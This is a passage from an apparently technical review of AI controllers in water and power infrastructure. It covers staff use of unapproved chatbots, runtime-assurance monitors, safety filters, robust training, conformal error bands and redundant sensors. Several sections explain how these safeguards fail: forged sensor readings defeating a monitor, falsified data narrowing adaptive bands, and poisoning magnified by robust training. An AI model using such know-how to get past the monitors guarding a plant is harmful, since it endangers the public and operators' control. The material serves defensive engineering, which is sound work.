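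A water utility could let an AI program set pump speeds on ordinary days, within pressure limits that a conventional PLC enforces. Operators would approve only rare and serious steps, such as cutting off a district after contamination. In a flood, managers would decide which customers to supply first. Operators would have far fewer decisions to make and could give each one more attention.

The reply is persuasive about attention, but it gives the AI more active control, which CISA advises utilities to limit. Pumping is also slow enough for a person to keep up, so the argument from speed does not apply. The case for automatic operation therefore rests on the PLC's limits, which must hold even when the AI is wrong. Someone also has to notice that routine operation has ended, perhaps while already under stress, and the paper reports no experiment on how well people switch between arrangements.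 A utility could reduce the problem by setting triggers in advance that automatically return control to the operator, such as two pressure gauges that disagree or demand beyond anything in the training data.

### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

Both texts assume that a utility knows which AI it uses. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, found that many operators do not. They interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators in water, energy and communications between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of the 27, staff were using AI tools without approval. The other operator had blocked such tools early. Some interviewees thought 80 or 90% of their colleagues were using unapproved tools.

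Most of them used public chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations or write code. Some had uploaded engineering drawings and spreadsheets. CISA asks utilities to protect engineering drawings in particular, because they stay useful to an attacker for years. One organisation's monitoring software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees described the incidents so far as minor and well-intentioned.

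The managers also reported no unapproved AI agents and no use in safety-critical work. These findings are less reliable than the finding that unapproved use is common, because managers can report only what they know about, and several said staff also used personal phones. Some of the people using unapproved tools were administrators with wide access to company systems.

The causes of unapproved AI use make a ban hard to enforce. Staff wanted to save time, while some employers planned their spending four or five years at a time. Vendors also switched on AI features in software that the employer had already approved, so employees could break the rules without installing anything. Several interviewees feared that blocking chatbots would push their use onto personal devices, where nobody could monitor it. Many organisations instead offered an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, which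 reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

The AI Act barely covers the use of general chatbots to help run critical infrastructure. Its high-risk duties depend on the purpose for which a company offers a system, and makers of general chatbots do not offer them for running pumps. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the vendor's duties, but it is unclear whether a single question from an operator would count. The July amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

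CISA's recommended list of AI components would also miss these tools unless the utility asked its staff what they use. If an operator distrusted the pump adviser and asked a chatbot on a personal phone for a second opinion, the utility's logs would show that a person had reviewed the recommendation, but not that the person had consulted another AI.

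## Engineering measures against both kinds of threat

CISA asks utilities to have a fallback, and the EU AI Act requires robustness, but engineers still have to work out how to provide them. They can back up the learned controller with a simple one, train the model for conditions worse than those in its data, measure how uncertain its forecasts are, or keep sensors, other models and staff that can work without it. Each measure depends on assumptions that an attacker or a changing climate can break.

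### A simple controller behind the learned one

Runtime assurance lets a learned controller run a plant only while a simpler controller could still take over safely. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a verified safe controller, a monitor and a mechanism for switching between the controllers.

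Suppose a tank holds up to 1,000 cubic metres of stormwater before treatment. An AI program sets the inlet valve and tries to keep the tank fairly full, because any water it turns away flows untreated into a river. At worst, water enters 50 cubic metres a minute faster than the pumps remove it. The valve takes 90 seconds to close, and a cautious engineer assumes the full flow until it has shut. Up to 75 cubic metres can therefore enter after the order to close, so the monitor must take over from the AI at 925 cubic metres. The general rule is

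$$L = C - q\,t - e$$

where *L* is the level at which the monitor takes over, *C* the tank's capacity, *q* the largest net inflow and *t* the closing time. The last term, *e*, is the most by which the sensor may read too low, which is zero in this example.

The rule assumes nothing about the AI, so the valve would still close in time if a badly trained or poisoned model tried to overfill the tank. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this separation as the main attraction, because engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. It also warns that a common way of certifying such systems breaks the separation. For example, if an engineer set *q* at 30 because the AI had never filled the tank faster than that, the rule would depend on the AI's past behaviour, and the next version might fill the tank faster. The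 figure of 50 depends only on the pipes and pumps, so it remains valid after retraining.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of its target. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional controller that adjusts voltage and frequency as the load changes. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated whether the network's next command could take the system to a state from which the fallback could not recover. If so, the fallback took over.

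One test used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage to check that the monitor did not intervene too early. The monitor intervened after 127 time steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have left the safe range. The trained network never triggered the monitor in 100 ordinary runs on each version of the microgrid. In the simplest version, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback.

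Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states for those where the network would give an unsafe command, and found between five and eight in each version. All led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor. However, the runs began in those states, so the monitor was reading the microgrid's true condition. They left noise and uncertainty about the equipment's behaviour to later work.

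Evidence from real equipment comes mostly from cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. A local control system checked every command against its own limits, and operators could return to the old fixed rules at any time. The gain in cooling efficiency rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google accepted smaller savings to keep the AI within a narrow operating range.

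*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% from live tests at two other facilities. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned program at those facilities adjusted only the targets of the existing controller, which took over whenever no safe action remained. These projects show that the arrangement works in daily use, but they did not include tests against an attacker or weather the systems were not designed for.

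Heavier storms can make the tank's limit too high. If they raise the largest net inflow from 50 to 80 cubic metres a minute, 120 cubic metres can enter while the valve closes, so the monitor must take over at 880 cubic metres instead of 925. Otherwise, up to 45 cubic metres could spill. Operators would have no warning, because the old limit works in every ordinary storm.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an outdated limit on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles (*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*). A safety program used the vehicle's mass and braking force to correct the learned driver's commands. When the researchers made the vehicle heavier or its brakes weaker without updating the safety program, the vehicle crashed. Updating those figures removed the collisions at every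 setting they tried, although a vehicle with weak brakes then reached its goal less often. Retraining the driver as well usually made little difference. For the tank, this suggests reviewing the inflow figure after each record rainfall, before spending money on retraining the AI.

A false level reading defeats the monitor whether its limit is 925 or 880. If the sensor reads 100 cubic metres too low, the valve closes 100 cubic metres too late, and up to that much spills. An ageing sensor has the same effect, but engineers can estimate its likely drift and subtract that amount as *e*. They cannot do this for an attacker, who can choose a larger error.

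An attacker could also make the sensor read too high, which would close the valve during a storm and send untreated water into the river while the tank was half empty. And a limit does not prevent harm that occurs while the system stays within it, as the laboratory attacks on the simulated heating system showed.

### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts a command only if

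$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the tank, *h* can be the empty space. With γ at 0.5 and one check a minute, the inflow may use up at most half of the empty space each minute. At 800 cubic metres the filter would allow 100 cubic metres a minute, which is more than can arrive, so it leaves the AI alone. At 900 it allows 50, at 950 it allows 25, and at 975 it allows 12.5. The tank can fill further than under the fixed switch at 925, but it does not overflow. A real filter would also have to allow for the time the valve takes to move.

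*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) tested such a filter around the ordinary controllers of two simulated grids. The filter could make small changes to the settings that control each generator's voltage and speed. When demand on a four-generator grid rose by 5% in 0.2 seconds, the voltage stayed within its limits only with the filter. When demand on a ten-generator grid rose by 20% in two seconds, the voltage collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With it, the grid survived to the end of the 3.8-second simulation, although some voltages left the permitted range.

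The filter could not enforce the limits in the harder tests because the generators' controls could not respond strongly enough. Each calculation also had to finish within 20 milliseconds, and in the hardest test the average was 15 milliseconds but the slowest took 87. Preparing the filter for a grid with 140 connection points took too long to be practical, and national grids have thousands.

*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a method that needs no central calculation. Each inverter, the device that connects a solar farm or battery to the grid, runs its own filter using local frequency measurements. The paper also calculates how far measurement errors could push the frequency past its limits. The method needs good measurements because it uses the rate at which frequency changes, and *Multi-time-scale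 Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating this rate directly can amplify noise.

According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), grid operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering such safeguards for new renewable generators. It adds that nobody yet knows how much the filters might limit a generator's ability to support the grid's frequency.

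Filters also work on AI that chooses between separate actions, such as switching power lines. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) added a filter to a learned agent on the 14-substation Grid2Op grid. Before each action, the filter simulated the next step and rejected any action that would overload a line. In runs of up to 200 steps, the agent lasted 164 steps on average without the filter and 188 with it. Runs using random actions that passed the filter lasted only 102 steps, so the filter cannot replace the planning of a good agent.

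After Malik disconnected a line, the agent without a filter failed within 50 steps on average. The filter helped it survive longer but had to reject many of its actions. A two-level agent with the filter performed best and lasted the full run.

The same arrangement suits language models. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a model proposes plans for recovering from a plant fault, and a program checks each one against the plant's operating limits and interlocks (automatic locks that block dangerous combinations of settings). If no plan passes, a safety fallback takes over.

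Adding a filter can have little effect on performance. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), a learned heating controller with a filter cut costs by 64.5% compared with fixed rules, only slightly less than without the filter, and the filter kept the building within its agreed limits on electricity use. But filters have to find the nearest safe command at every step, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters can make commands jump back and forth, which may wear out valves and switches. A Simplex switch avoids the repeated calculation, but it can let the learned controller operate only where engineers have proved that the fallback can recover.

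*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter can fail together with the AI if both rely on the same corrupted data. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a filter that kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of the drone's two sets of sensors was under attack. An attacker who controlled both sets would be much harder to defend against.

### Training for a worse mix of conditions

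Runtime assurance limits the damage from a bad model. Distributionally robust training tries to produce a better one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on past data, whereas robust training minimises the average loss on the worst mix of conditions within a certain distance of that data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

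θ stands for the model's settings, *P* for the distribution of the training data and *Q* for any other distribution. *D* measures how different *P* and *Q* are, and the radius ρ is the largest difference to prepare for. In practice, the training program repeatedly gives more weight to the kinds of day on which the model does badly, then adjusts the model to do better on them.

The earlier example of a demand forecast had a loss of 1 on normal days and 50 on days of extreme cold. Suppose engineers could also train a balanced model, with losses of 1.5 and 10, or a cautious one, with losses of 4 and 5. The average loss then depends on how many cold days a winter brings:

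| Share of cold days | Ordinary model | Balanced model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 10.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 25.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

If the radius allows no more than 1% of cold days, robust training selects the ordinary model. At 5% or 20%, it selects the balanced model, which performs only slightly worse in a normal winter. At 50%, it selects the cautious model, which has four times the ordinary model's loss on a normal day. The utility would have to accept that higher loss on every normal day to prepare for such a cold winter, which might not happen.

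Choosing the radius is therefore a judgement about the future. Statistical formulas typically shrink the radius as the data grows, because they allow for sampling error, but more data from the old climate does not help to predict the new one. An engineer can instead measure how far the harshest winters on record departed from the average and add a margin for climate change. If the record includes a bad winter, the engineer can also leave the worst winter out of training, try several radii and keep the radius that forecasts that winter best. Doumèche and colleagues used a similar idea when they tuned their French forecasts on the lockdown.

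The choice of *D* also matters. Some measures only let *Q* change how often each kind of day occurs. They would not have helped PJM before Winter Storm Elliott, because its training data contained no comparable cold to give more weight to. Other measures let *Q* change the readings themselves, including to temperatures outside the record. However, they usually keep the recorded demand unchanged, so the model learns to ignore small temperature changes and learns nothing about demand in record cold. If the limit applies to each reading separately, the formula becomes the worst-case loss under attack and the method becomes adversarial training, which helped Pan and colleagues' grid agent.

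Protecting a model against forged temperatures can make its forecasts worse in real cold. PJM's winter demand changes by about 1,050 MW per degree Fahrenheit. Suppose robust training reduces the model's response to 800 MW per degree. A forged change of 3°F would then shift the forecast by 2,400 MW instead of 3,150 MW. But in a real cold spell 20°F below normal, the model would underestimate demand by 5,000 MW.

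Robust training can also magnify poisoning. If the radius lets the share of cold days rise from 1% to 20%, each of those days counts 20 times as much. Rare storms and forged records both produce large errors, so the training program cannot separate them. Ten false days among a thousand could then have the influence of 200. The rare days are few enough to check by hand, and engineers should do so before using this method.

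### Error bands and the critical hour

Conformal prediction adds an error band to any forecast, using only the forecast's past errors. Suppose a utility ranks its forecast errors from 99 recent days that it did not use for training, and the 90th smallest is 2,100 MW. If tomorrow's forecast is 30,000 MW, the band runs from 27,900 to 32,100 MW. Provided that tomorrow resembles those 99 days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore inside the band. In general, with *n* past days and a permitted miss rate α, the utility uses the error in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

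The method works for any model and requires no assumption about the shape of the errors. But it requires future days to resemble past ones, and they don't in a lockdown or a record storm. It also gives no protection against forged inputs. A temperature forecast 3°F too low on one of PJM's hottest days causes an error of 7,800 MW, which a band of 2,100 MW would not include.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published an adaptive version in 2021. After each forecast, it adjusts the miss rate used to set the next band:

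$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate and *m* is 1 if the latest value fell outside the band and 0 if inside. The step size γ sets how fast the band adapts. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next band covers 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. A value inside the band raises the rate by 0.005, which makes the next band slightly narrower.

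This rule has a strong guarantee. Over *T* forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With hourly forecasts over a year, that is about 0.2 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the data, even if an opponent chose them.

The guarantee covers only the average, however, and a dispatcher cares most about a few hours. A miss rate of 10% permits 876 hours with misses a year. Even a target of 1% permits 88, which could include all ten of the worst hours of a winter storm. Nikseresht found when calculating reserves that forecast errors persist from hour to hour, so misses also tend to come in runs.

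Calm weather makes this worse. After 40 hours without a miss, the rate in the example has risen from 0.10 to 0.30, and the band covers only 70% of past errors. If a storm arrives then, the band is too narrow. After seven misses in a row, the rate falls below zero and the band becomes infinitely wide, so it always contains the true value but does not help the utility decide how many power plants to start. For day-ahead forecasts, the band widens only after the storm's first peak.

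An attacker could narrow the band by falsifying the demand readings to match the forecasts. Two days of falsified readings would raise the rate from 0.10 to 0.34.

Engineers can calibrate the band separately for extremely cold days, but if these are 1% of days, a utility sees only three or four a year. A 90% band needs at least nine past cold days, or about two and a half years of data. A 99% band needs 99, or about 27 years, by which time the climate and the customers will have changed.

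Error bands are more useful as warning signs than as guarantees. The Google cooling system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, propose using probabilistic forecasts of electricity prices to flag corrupted data as well as to predict the market. A water utility could return its pumps to a fixed schedule whenever the error band on its demand forecast became wider than its reserve could cover. This would follow an approach that Al-Refai and colleagues draw from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, in which a system detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for and then falls back. However, a narrow band would not prove that the data were genuine.

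### Sensors, models and people that fail separately

Three level sensors protect a tank better than one if the monitor uses the middle reading, because a single false value cannot pull the middle reading outside the range of the two correct ones. If each sensor has a 1% chance of failing during a storm and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about one storm in 3,400. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three, such as a software bug or a flooded cable duct, the rate rises to about one in 800, and a fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly lower it.

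*GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Copies of a machine-learning model also tend to make the same mistakes, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of more copies. Running physics-based and learned weather models side by side follows the same principle.

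For the tank, a pressure gauge at the bottom and an ultrasonic sensor at the top would fail for different reasons, but an intruder on the plant's network could still falsify both readings. A mechanical float switch, set to trip at 925 cubic metres and wired directly to the valve, has no network connection to attack. It would close the valve whatever the AI and the other sensors reported.

The fixed switch's isolation becomes a drawback when the climate changes, because somebody has to go to the tank and move the switch to 880. Engineers can change a software limit from the control room in seconds, but so can an intruder who reaches the control room. Linking the limit automatically to a model of the plant, as Stolz and colleagues did, makes updates even faster but gives an attacker one more thing to alter. A reasonable compromise is a fixed switch that somebody checks every year, with a lower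 software limit that engineers can adjust before a storm.

Physical calculations provide another independent check. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a safety program for industrial plants that compares sensor readings with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant. It raises an alarm if the two agree but the amounts of water do not add up, or if the amounts add up but the readings and the simulation suddenly diverge. To avoid an alarm, an attacker would have to falsify the readings, the simulation and the balance between them without a visible jump.

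When operators cannot trust the sensors, the monitor or the network, they have to run the plant manually. The attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 are the best-known examples. After the first, staff restored the supply within hours, largely by operating substation switches by hand. A company whose staff had never done this would probably have taken much longer.

Heavier rain also leaves less time for manual operation. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to reach a 1,000 cubic metre tank and 90 seconds to close the valve. At an inflow of 50 cubic metres a minute, 575 cubic metres can enter in that time, so the control room must send the technician by the time the tank holds 425. At 80 cubic metres a minute, 920 can enter, so it must send the technician by the time the tank holds 80. A plan that worked in the old climate would now require someone to be at the tank before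 the rain starts.

Running a plant by hand for one day a month takes up about 3% of the AI's working time. If the AI saves 9% of the energy bill, as at one of the cooling sites, the exercise reduces that saving by about 0.3 percentage points and also requires staff time. The exercises should include a night shift and a day with false readings on the screens, since an attacker would probably choose a moment when few staff were present. An attacker could also trigger the fallback repeatedly to exhaust the staff. As the blackout in San Francisco showed, a fallback that relies on people fails when too many systems need them at once.

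A small utility cannot afford every measure, so the tank's float switch should come first, because it is cheap and works against a bad model, a forged reading and most network intruders. A second type of sensor and regular practice should come next. Robust training and error bands improve the AI's performance and reduce how often the fallback has to act, but neither can stop an overflow.

The table compares these measures with two from the earlier cases, adversarial training and frequent retraining.

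| Measure | Sudden shift | Slow drift | Adversarial input | Poisoning | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance and safety filters | Good while the limits fit the new conditions | Weakens until engineers update the limits | Good if the monitor has true readings | Good, because the limit does not depend on the model | Fails if the intruder controls readings, limits or equipment |
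| Distributionally robust training | Good within the radius, if similar days are in the data | Some protection, but no adaptation | Helps only if the radius covers altered readings | Can increase the damage | None |
| Conformal bands, fixed | Too narrow | Become unreliable | None | False data can distort them | None |
| Conformal bands, adaptive | Adjust after the first misses | Good on average | Little | An attacker can narrow them | None |
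| Independent sensors | Help only if readings are wrong | Reveal an ageing sensor | Good unless the attacker reaches most of them | Help to expose false training data | Good if one works off the network |
| Diverse models | Good if their weaknesses differ | Some protection, since they may drift apart | Good unless one forgery fools them all | Good if they learn from separate data | Little if they share a network |
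| Practised manual operation | Good if staff have enough time | Good | Good if staff have independent readings | Good | Often the last option that still works |
| Adversarial training | Mixed, and can weaken the response to real extremes | Little | Good against attacks like those in training | None | None |
| Frequent retraining | Good after a delay | Good | None | Gives attackers more opportunities | None |
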